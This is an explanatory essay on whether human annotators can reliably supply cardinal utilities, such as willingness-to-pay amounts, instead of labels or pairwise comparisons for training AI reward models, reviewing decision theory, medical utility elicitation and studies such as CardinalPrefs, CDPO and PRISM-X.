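# Can annotators reliably supply utilities instead of labels for AI training data?

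## What annotators can be asked for: labels, comparisons, ratings and utilities

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. They pay or recruit annotators to read questions and candidate answers and record which answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. A chatbot then learns to give more answers of the favoured kind. These records leave out how much better the good answer is, and how much harm the bad one would do. A utility would add this information, because it is a number for how good an outcome or an answer is, on a scale where the size of the differences means something. Decision theorists defined such numbers in the 1940s, health economists have long collected them from patients and the public, and some AI researchers now want to collect them from annotators. Researchers disagree about whether people can give utilities reliably, and the answer depends a good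 deal on exactly what people are asked.

### One medical question, four kinds of judgement

Suppose a woman tells a medical chatbot that her calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. Suppose also that four out of five such cases are caused by a strained muscle, and the fifth by a potentially fatal blood clot. The chatbot can give one of three answers: rest at home, go to an emergency department tonight, or take a friend's leftover blood thinners.

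A **label** names the correct answer. An annotator who goes by the likeliest diagnosis marks "rest at home" correct and the other two incorrect. These marks can train a reward model, which is a model (usually a language model with a small extra output layer) that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, a score. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot itself. With labels as data, the score is the probability that the answer is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual penalty that training tries to make small. For an answer with label $z$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and predicted probability $q$, it is

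$$-\left[z \log q + (1-z)\log(1-q)\right].$$

The needless trip and the borrowed pills both have $z=0$, so training pushes both scores towards zero, and nothing in the data shows that the pills are the dangerous mistake.

Some test sets now record how much errors matter alongside the labels. For *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), three radiologists graded every wrong option in 169 multiple-choice questions by the likely clinical consequence if a clinician chose it. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of language models in which some errors matter more than others, uses language models as judges and gives them a simpler task. Each judge looks at a handful of questions and picks the ones where a wrong answer would matter most and least. Both projects use these judgments to evaluate models, not to train them.

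A **comparison** is a judgement of which of two answers is better. It is the standard raw material for chatbots, according to the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and when annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking up into pairs. Most systems then assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two hidden scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A:

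$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them.

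Comparisons are ordinal data, which give only the order of the answers. Cardinal data also give the sizes of the gaps between them. The distinction matters because the later steps use those sizes. Training raises the chatbot's average score, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work out, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. If two answers were equally likely at the start and $\beta = 1$, a one-point gap in score makes the better answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a three-point gap makes it about 20 times as likely. Annotators reported none of these sizes, and researchers dispute how well the inferred gaps match what people care about.

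A **rating** is a number or grade for a single answer on a fixed scale. In principle, it carries far more information than a comparison. As *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out, a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a comparison gives one bit. However, a rating loses that advantage if it is noisy enough.

Developers sometimes collect ratings but use only their order. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) built a set of psychiatric questions with five answer options each. Their questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct option, which is a label. Their questions on triage (how urgently a patient needs care) and record-keeping have several defensible options, so eight clinicians rated every option from 0 to 100 for how valid they thought it was. This produced 657 sets of ratings on 57 questions.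 The team then reduced these cardinal ratings to ordinal comparisons, so that a 90 against a 10 and a 51 against a 50 both became "the first beats the second". They dropped ties and used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into probabilities. They had a sensible reason for discarding the sizes of the differences, since some clinicians rate more strictly than others, and comparing options within one clinician's answers removes much of that variation.

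A **utility** goes into training with its size intact. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask annotators how much they would pay to have answer $y'$ in place of answer $y$. Calling the amount $w$, they fit the reward model by making the squared error

$$\left(r(y') - r(y) - w\right)^2$$

as small as possible over the whole dataset. An improvement with $w=5$ then counts for exactly as much as five improvements with $w=1$.

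### When the likeliest answer is not the best advice

The sizes of utilities are used to calculate an answer's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the calf story, the best outcome, with a utility of 1, is that she rests at home and has only a strain. The worst, with a utility of 0, is that she rests at home with a clot. An emergency visit has a utility of 0.90 if it was a strain, since she has lost an evening and some money, and 0.95 if doctors find a clot and treat it.

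| Advice | Strain (probability 0.8) | Clot (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rest at home | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Emergency visit | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

An annotator who writes "benign", the most likely label, has made no mistake, but the visit is still the better advice, at 0.91 compared with 0.80.

(It may look odd that a treated clot scores above a wasted evening. Nothing hangs on it. Subtracting the same amount from both entries in the clot column lowers both expected utilities equally, and the gap between them stays at 0.11.)

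How likely must a clot be before the visit wins? Physicians have had a formula for this since the 1970s, from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. As Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, present it, one takes the extra cost of failing to act when action was needed, divides it by the extra cost of acting when it wasn't, and calls the ratio $r$. The threshold probability is

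$$p^* = \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Here $r = (0.95-0)/(1-0.90) = 9.5$, so $p^* = 1/10.5$, or about 0.095. If the probability of a clot is between 0.095 and 0.5, a strain is the most likely diagnosis, but the best advice is still to go in. Nixon and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, for cases where nobody can specify in advance how bad every outcome would be. At a 20% chance of disease, action makes sense if under-treating is at least four times as bad as over-treating. An annotator might be able to answer "is a missed clot more than four times as bad as a wasted evening?" without having to give the exact ratio of 9.5.

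### What makes a number a utility

An annotator who only ranks the four endings hasn't supplied enough to choose between a visit and staying home. From worst to best, the order is home with a clot, visit with a strain, visit with a clot, and home with a strain. Any numbers that rise in that order represent it equally well. If the annotator keeps the 0 and the 1 but gives the two visits 0.50 and 0.60, the expected utility of the visit drops to 0.52 while staying home remains at 0.80. The advice changes to staying home, even though the order is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concludes more generally that consistent choices among risky prospects need a cardinal scale.

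In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got such a scale out of gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey had already suggested in 1926. Give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. For anything in between, look for the gamble on those two that the person finds exactly as good. If a wasted evening for certain is as good to her as a 90% chance of the best ending with a 10% chance of the worst, then its utility is 0.90. They proved that a person's preferences over gambles fit some set of utilities, in the sense that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, exactly when the preferences meet four conditions:

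- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't reverse her preference between them.

Real people violate the last condition. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities produces both choices, so people who make both don't have utilities in the strict sense, and asking more carefully can't elicit them.

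Where utilities exist, their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. If $u$ represents a person's preferences, so does $u' = a u + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. For example, let $u' = 4u + 1$. The four endings now score 5, 1, 4.6 and 4.8, and the visit still has the higher expected utility, at 4.64 against 4.20 for home. Saying that "a wasted evening is 90% as good as the best ending" is therefore meaningless, because the figure is 92% on the new scale. Ratios of differences don't change. A missed clot lowers utility by 0.95 and a wasted evening by 0.10 on the first scale, and by 3.8 and 0.4 on the second. The ratio is 9.5 on both scales, and the threshold of 0.095 depends only on that ratio.

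Reward models allow a little more freedom in how answers are scored. Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant, and adding a different constant for each question, doesn't change which chatbot comes out best. The zero can therefore differ between questions, but the unit must stay the same so that the value of a better answer about a calf can be compared with the value of a better answer about a cover letter.

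### The utility of what?

The four numbers in the middle of the table are values of outcomes. The two on the right are for pieces of advice, and they depend on how likely a clot is. Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory rests on this separation, with beliefs concerning the state of the world and desires concerning what happens to us (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Medical decision analysis adopted this separation. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) give the case of a fairly short 14-year-old whose doctor is considering growth hormone. Clinical studies can estimate how likely the injections are to add two centimetres, but not what two centimetres are worth to the boy.

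An annotator's rating of "rest at home" from 0 to 100 combines how likely they think each outcome is with how much they value it. Two annotators could agree on all four outcome values and still rank the answers in opposite orders. If one thinks a clot has a 20% chance, they rate home 80 and the visit 91, while the other, who thinks the chance is 5%, rates them 95 and 90. The rating alone also can't show which probabilities and values produced it. A rating of 80 for staying home could come from someone who puts the clot at 20% and the value of an untreated clot at 0, or from someone who puts the clot at 40% and thinks going untreated is only half as bad.

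Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how this goes wrong in training. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a step to the left. A learning system that assumes her beliefs are correct infers that she likes the left edge. The same mistake can arise in chess, where a player often favours lines that capture the queen, but only because she expects them to win. Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling each choice as based on the reward so far plus the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what comes next. The system then attributes the person's errors to that estimate rather than to her goals. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reviews several such attempts, including this one.

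In much chatbot annotation, the annotator reads two texts and forms a general impression of their quality, based on accuracy, completeness, tone and whatever else the annotator notices. This impression is neither a judgment of outcomes nor an expected utility. Whitfill and Slocum's data seem to be of this kind, judging by their examples. One annotator valued replacing a bare spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures at 6.34, while the difference between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. Those sizes are plausible, but nobody specified what the user would do with the answer or what would follow, and expressing an impression in money doesn't make it the value of an outcome. The clinicians' 0-to-100 "validity" ratings are also general impressions.

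Asking about outcomes, where possible, has the clear advantage that the annotator supplies only the values, while the probabilities come from someone who knows them. If better evidence puts the chance of a clot at 5%, the same four values give expected utilities of 0.95 for home and about 0.90 for the visit, with no new annotation. However, somebody has to list the outcomes first. This takes a minute for a swollen calf, but it is hard to see where to begin with a request to improve a poem.

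### Four ways to ask

Health economists measure most utilities on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used three procedures to measure utilities with the same 100 people. The participants were dermatology patients who did not have the condition. They looked at a picture of a face with a moderate case of small red growths and imagined having it for their remaining 57 years.

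In the **standard gamble**, the person chooses between living in the imperfect state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability $p$ and otherwise death. The interviewer moves $p$ up and down until the person can't choose. The gamble's expected utility is $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0$, so at that point

$$u = p.$$

On average, the participants accepted a 9% risk of immediate death, which gives a utility of 0.91. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* describes this method as the gold standard because it involves risk and follows directly from the theory. But Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, consider it practically impossible for people to state the exact $p$ with confidence, and prefer yes-or-no questions. If someone would take the gamble at 80%, their utility for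 the sure outcome is at most 0.80, and if they refuse, it is at least 0.80. Four well-placed questions narrow the range to a sixteenth of the scale, but the last ones are the hardest because the two options are then nearly equal in value.

The **time trade-off** does without probabilities. The person finds the number of years $t$ in full health that is as good as $T$ years in the worse state. If each year counts equally, the first is worth $t$ and the second $u \times T$, and so

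$$u = \frac{t}{T}.$$

Participants in the same study gave up 6.8 of their 57 years, which gives a utility of 0.88 (50.2/57). Studies more often use a ten-year period, as Angyal, Lakatos and colleagues (2023) did in Hungary in *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*. A patient who would give up two of the ten years has a utility of 0.8. The smallest amount patients could give up was six months, so utilities could only be measured in steps of 0.05. The method suits states that last, so it is a poor fit for a wasted evening and unsuitable for most chatbot answers.

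A **rating scale** is the quickest. The person marks a point on a line from 0 to 100, and

$$u = \frac{\text{score}}{100}.$$

People rated the face 68, or 0.68, well below what their own trades and gambles implied. Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because the ends of the line can be defined differently. Zero meant a state equivalent to death for Lu and colleagues, but the worst health the patient could imagine for Angyal and colleagues. Many researchers don't regard the score as a true utility, because the person gives up nothing and risks nothing.

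**Willingness to pay** asks for the most a person would give to get one thing instead of another. If each extra euro is worth the same to her, then the amount $w$ measures a difference directly:

$$u(y') - u(y) = w.$$

The Hungarian patients chose from sixteen monthly sums between nothing and 100,000 forints, or named their own. On average, they said they would pay 845 euros a year to be free of their current symptoms. That figure can't be converted to a utility between 0 and 1 without knowing how much they would pay to go from the worst outcome to the best. The equal-euros assumption is easier to accept for small differences between two chatbot answers, but it becomes doubtful well before the stakes are as high as a blood clot. Both the patients and Whitfill and Slocum's annotators only stated sums and did not have to pay them.

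## The case for asking annotators for utilities

Training cannot improve every answer a chatbot gives, because the same weights produce all of them and a penalty limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. A run that improves its cover letters may make its medical advice slightly worse. Training therefore has to favour some improvements over others, and people who want utilities from annotators argue that ordinary comparison data leave that choice to chance. Whitfill and Slocum have made the argument most fully, with a proof, a dataset and three experiments.

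### Two developers with the same data

Their theorem concerns any procedure that takes comparisons between answers to the same question and returns one of the models a developer could feasibly train. No such procedure always returns the model the developer likes best, however many comparisons it gets. The proof needs only two questions. With the swollen calf and a cover letter as examples, it goes like this:

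1. A developer can release model A or model B. They behave identically, except that A gives the better answer about the calf and B writes the better letter.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on both of those judgements. One values the better medical answer at 9 and the better letter at 1, so she prefers A. The other runs a careers service, values them at 1 and 9, and prefers B.
3. Faithful annotators record the same thing for either developer: A wins on the calf and B wins on the letter. Collecting more comparisons only repeats these two verdicts.
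4. The procedure therefore receives identical data in both cases and returns the same model. If it returns A, it fails the careers service. If it returns B, it fails the other developer.

Both developers satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the failure has nothing to do with irrational preferences.

The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same question. Ordinary data contain no judgements that span questions, but comparisons could supply them. An annotator who saw both pairs could say whether she would rather have the better medical answer or the better letter, and that one comparison would be enough to tell the two developers apart. Whitfill and Slocum prefer numbers because comparing whole models is slow (they guess that an annotator might need weeks to choose between GPT-4o and Grok 3), while one amount per question is enough to work out every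 trade-off.

The theorem also doesn't matter in practice if one feasible model gives the best answer to everything. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with, so the answers clearly don't all improve together. Some of these comparisons may have got worse through imperfect learning rather than a trade-off.

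Developers who use comparisons can estimate how strongly people prefer one response to another with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the strength from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would pick a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and sound health advice over dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same gap even though the second matters more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which gives no frequency for that pair. Defenders of comparisons reply that frequencies across many choices do reveal strength of preference.

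Whitfill and Slocum set aside disagreement between people by treating the preference as the developer's own. Halpern and colleagues explain that with many users, comparisons can mislead even on a single question with two answers. Suppose a new answer leaves a quarter of users 6 points better off and the rest 0.8 points worse off, and each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The new answer wins only 48% of comparisons, yet it raises average utility by 0.9 points. A population in which everyone is 0.07 points worse off would produce the same 48%. A developer can't tell the two populations apart from the win rate, even though they call for opposite decisions.

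*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the damage by dividing the best average utility that training could reach if it knew everyone's utilities by the average it does reach. Halpern and colleagues give bounds on this ratio for utilities between 0 and 1, using a parameter $\eta$ for how sharply choices follow utility. At $\eta = 20$, an annotator picks the better of two answers 88% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1. For large $\eta$, the ratio can reach about $\eta/2$ in the worst case for any method that gets one comparison per annotator, which would be around 10 at $\eta = 20$. For standard reward modelling, it can reach at least twice that. Typical losses may be far smaller.

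Halpern and colleagues find that, under suitable assumptions, asking each annotator for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, recovers much of the missing information without requiring numbers. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers the strength of a preference from signals such as the time an annotator took, without asking an extra question.

### From amounts of money to a trained model

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would be willing to pay instead of asking for grades. Their reasons are that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1, and that annotators already know how to think in dollars. Dollar amounts are also comparable across questions.

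The paper justifies the method with a second theorem, adapted from decision theory. In this theorem, a question corresponds to a state of the world, an answer to an outcome, and a chatbot to an action whose outcome depends on the state. If the developer's preferences over chatbots meet the four conditions, a chatbot's value is the sum, over all questions, of the average reward of its answers. If money also has constant value, the amount $w$ equals the difference in reward between two answers. Fitting the reward model by squared error therefore recovers the true rewards, up to a constant for each question, and maximising the average reward yields the chatbot the developer likes best.

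This guarantee requires true amounts for every pair of answers to every question. The theorem is about the developer's preferences, but hired annotators supply the amounts, so they have to share the developer's sense of what matters or at least guess it correctly.

A version of DPO uses the amounts without a separate reward model. In the idealised case from the previous section, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One can turn this around and read the reward off the probabilities. Let $\pi_0$ be the original chatbot, $\pi$ the trained one and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The implied reward of answer $y$ to question $x$ is then $\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$, plus a constant that cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Training makes the following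 as small as possible over the dataset:

$$\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_0(y'|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - w\right)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum call this cardinal direct preference optimisation, or CDPO. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a rescaled amount of 0.2, the training target is to multiply the odds of the better answer against the worse one by $e^2$, or about 7. An amount of 0.4 raises that factor to about 55. Ordinary DPO has no such target and rewards a wider gap according to the same curve in every pair, even if the better answer corrects a comma in one pair and a dose in another.

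### Five annotators, 25,000 amounts

To build their dataset, CardinalPrefs, Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, at about $15 an hour. The annotators gave over 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per item, which is anecdotal but plausible, since most of the work is reading the answers. The dataset includes both sums of money and relative values, for which annotators gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and valued the others relative to it.

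The evidence on reliability is thin. Each item in the training data has an amount from only one annotator. On a small separate set, Whitfill and Slocum found a "congruence" between annotators of about 67%, but they don't report the size of the set or define the measure. If it is the share of pairs on which two annotators preferred the same answer, guessing would give 50%, and the figure measures agreement on which answer is better, not on the amounts. They also paid bonuses for congruence, which gave annotators a reason to guess what the others would write. They report no repeat judgements by the same person, so we can't tell from this dataset whether an annotator would give the same amount again. They did at least publish an agreement figure. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major papers on training from human feedback found that most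 methods sections had none.

As further evidence of quality, Whitfill and Slocum report that the amounts form a smooth distribution with a single peak after rescaling for each annotator's spread. The distribution is narrower than a logistic curve, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That argument is weak because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the randomness in a single choice and makes no assumption about how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

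Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model on the amounts and another on the comparisons, then tested how well each predicted the amounts on unseen pairs. The model trained on amounts had a 56% lower squared error. Some of this difference is probably because that model learned how large the amounts usually are, which lowers its error even if it can't distinguish an important improvement from a trivial one. They don't report the correlation between predicted and stated amounts, a measure that would have avoided this problem.

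### Three training experiments

Whitfill and Slocum ran an experiment that comes close to testing the annotators themselves. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, annotators recorded which answer was better and what they would pay for it. They also gave an overall preference between the two models. Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO and CDPO separately to train a mixture of the two models, adjusting only $\theta$, the share given to model A. A method succeeded if it gave more than half of the mixture to the model the annotator preferred overall.

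The algebra is simple if each model has one fixed answer per prompt. Count an amount as positive when A's answer is better and negative when B's is. The best $\theta$ for CDPO then satisfies

$$\lambda \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \frac{w_1+w_2+w_3}{3},$$

so CDPO favours whichever model has the larger total. DPO favours whichever wins two of the three prompts. If A's one win is worth 5 and B's two wins are worth 1 each, DPO chooses B and CDPO chooses A.

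CDPO chose correctly in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The whole difference comes from the 48 cases in which the methods disagreed. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. The counts overlap because a tie in the annotator's overall judgement counted as a success for both methods. Without the 12 ties, CDPO was right in 32 of 36 cases.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the amounts carry information, because pure noise would not have beaten a simple count of wins. It is limited evidence of reliability, though. If the same person gave the amounts and the overall preference, as the description suggests, she could have reached that preference by adding up her own amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded this one after it looked promising, so that selection may account for some of the advantage.

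In another experiment, a reward model stood in for the annotators and scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by both methods. DPO used only which answer had the higher score, while CDPO used the exact difference. When the same kind of reward model scored the results, CDPO's average gain over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and most of its advantage came on pairs with medium or large differences. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that utilities would be worth collecting even if they yielded only a tenth as much data, though their step counts support a seventh. The experiment shows how much accurate utilities could improve training, but not whether people can supply them, since no annotator judged these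 pairs.

With the real amounts from CardinalPrefs, the results are much less impressive. On held-out pairs, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On Arena-Hard, an automated test of how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% and DPO 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe this as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost heavily and the paper gives no margins of error.

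They had expected CDPO to get the important pairs right more often, not to get more pairs right overall. Weighting each pair by its amount widens CDPO's lead over DPO, to 56.7% against 52.8%. That test uses the annotators' amounts as the measure of importance, so it can't show that the amounts are right. A fairer check used the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the importance of each difference. With those weights, CDPO scored 49.0% and DPO 46.0%. CDPO was also slightly ahead on improvements of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and well behind on those of style (55.6% against 66.7%). The pattern fits the theory, but the scores changed a great deal with the penalty weight.

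| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | DPO, pairs equal | CDPO, pairs equal | DPO, weighted by amount | CDPO, weighted by amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO never does worse than DPO in this table, which counts in its favour. But its lead with equal weighting ranges from 0 to 15 points, and at the strongest penalty both methods do worse than a coin toss. I would not put much weight on any single figure.

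### What 530 chatbot users would pay

A larger study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how consistent such amounts are. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified model, two had further training on human preferences, and one had a prompt describing the user. Participants ranked the four, rated each from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The payments were hypothetical, as in CardinalPrefs.

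On average, the amounts people would pay agree closely with the ratings. The two trained models scored 5.78 and 4.33 points higher than the unmodified model, and people would pay 43 and 33 cents more for them. The prompted model scored 3.61 points lower, and people would pay 22 cents less for it. These differences amount to 7.4, 7.6 and 6.1 cents per point, so the gaps on the two scales are nearly proportional, as one would expect if both measured the same underlying utility.

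Individuals were less consistent. The model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72.3% of cases, and the one they ranked first in 68.8%. Guessing among four models would give 25%, so the answers were far from random, but people contradicted themselves in roughly three cases out of ten within a single session. An average over hundreds of people may be a usable utility even when one person's judgement isn't. CardinalPrefs has only one person's judgement per item, so a reward model has to average across different questions instead.

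### The argument from medicine

Yu and colleagues take the idea of utilities from medical decision analysis. They argue that value judgements enter medical models at every stage, whether or not anyone measures them. One of their examples is a simple equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to set drug doses and decide who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but treating accuracy as the main goal was itself a value judgement. Hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay transplants, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without race.

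Language models contain many more such judgements. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot. They also show that a user can tell GPT-4 to consider growth hormone for a short teenager from the viewpoint of his doctor, his parents or his insurer. They think both probabilities and utilities are worth measuring, even when both are uncertain. I think the strongest general reason for eliciting utilities is that the model will contain values anyway, and people can only check or dispute them once somebody has written them down.

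Interviewing every patient takes too long, so medical researchers survey a random sample of the public to obtain a set of utilities that analysts can apply to many decisions. AI developers could similarly carefully measure the values of a limited list of outcomes, instead of collecting tens of thousands of quick judgements about whole answers.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting and using utilities is difficult. Elicitation mostly happens in controlled studies, which miss much of what people go through when they face a real decision. The answers can be biased and can change with wording and context, and the methods are hard to scale up. A group's average may not fit the individual patient, and the patient, the doctor and the insurer may have utilities that no procedure can reconcile. Yu and colleagues also point to methods that evaluate a predictive model without asking anyone for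 utilities, and they never propose that annotators should supply utilities as training data. Because they favour making values explicit but leave open who should state them and how, their article supports Whitfill and Slocum only indirectly.

### Annotators who gave probabilities

Before the work on willingness to pay, AI researchers had already collected probabilities instead of labels from annotators. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small, blurry pictures in ten categories such as frog and truck. An earlier project had collected single labels from about 51 people per picture and used the share of votes as a measure of uncertainty. But votes can hide uncertainty. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a frog and 49% sure that it shows a bird, they will all vote for the frog. Comparisons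 have the same weakness, since annotators may all prefer an option that is only slightly better.

Collins and colleagues asked 248 people for the most likely category of a picture and its probability, a second candidate if they had one, and any categories that were clearly impossible. They collected about six responses for each of 1,000 pictures, most of which they chose because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Image classifiers trained on these responses did about as well as classifiers trained on the 51 votes per picture. The average prediction penalty (lower is better) was 1.37 with these responses, 1.33 with the votes, and 2.03 with ordinary single labels.

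This method needed fewer people but took more of their time in total. A response took 32 seconds and a vote took 1.8, so six responses took 192 seconds, compared with about 92 for 51 votes. Asking for only the most likely category and its probability would have cut the 192 seconds to an estimated 77, with little loss in performance. The probabilities may not have added much, and most of the benefit may have come from letting people name a second category. When the researchers ignored the probabilities and split the weight evenly between each person's top two categories, the penalty rose only from 1.28 to 1.30, well within the margin of error.

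Unlike Whitfill and Slocum, Collins and colleagues checked whether people gave consistent answers. Each participant saw two of the pictures twice. About 7% of people changed which category they rated most likely, and among the rest, the probability they gave that category changed by 6% on average. These results are encouraging, but the repeats came within one batch of 27 pictures, and the researchers warn that "50%" may not mean the same thing to every annotator.

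Researchers have since applied finer judgements to preference data too. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* extends reward models to answers such as "slightly better" and "tied", and proves that the extra detail helps them learn, provided the grades are right on average. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recommends confidence calibration among other safeguards for preference labelling. But confidence is different from utility, because an annotator can be 99% sure that correcting a spelling mistake improves an answer and still think the improvement is worth almost nothing. Probabilities are also easier to check. If someone says that each of a hundred pictures has a 70% chance of showing a frog, about seventy of them should show one, but there is no similar test for a claim that a better answer is worth $6.

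## The case for asking only for comparisons and working out the strength of preference

Many AI researchers would rather not ask annotators for figures like that $6. They ask for choices, which people find easier to give, and work out the strength of preference from how often people choose each answer, how quickly they decide, how much they agree with each other, or which trade-offs they accept.

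### Why comparisons became the standard

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that chatbot developers later followed. They wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs towards goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a good backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers trained the backflip with 900 choices of their own, made in less than an hour.

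Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The paper gives no figures for this, so the claim rests on practical experience. They also tested comparisons against scores in training, but with error-free judgements from a computer. On the robot tasks, a reward model did much better when it learned from comparisons than when it learned to predict the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The experiment shows that even perfect scores can be hard to train on, but not how well people give scores.

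The psychological argument is that a rating has no fixed reference point. An annotator has to decide what a score of 70 means and apply that standard consistently across hundreds of answers, but the standard tends to depend on how good the system's answers usually are. In a comparison, the other answer is the reference point, just as most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what either weighs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes comparisons as less prone to bias and inconsistency than ratings. It adds that each comparison carries little information, so a reward model can easily learn to reward an accidental feature of the winning answers instead of what people liked about them.

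This argument is good against ratings but weaker against utilities. Whitfill and Slocum point out that their annotators also compare two answers side by side before they name a sum. Defenders of comparisons have to show that the sum is unnecessary because the strength of a preference can be worked out from choices alone.

### Reading strength from the odds

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability, and it also works in reverse. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, then

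$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 75% gives a gap in value of 1.1, and 90% gives 2.2. The idea is that people waver between answers of nearly equal value and agree when one is far better, so the amount of wavering measures the gap.

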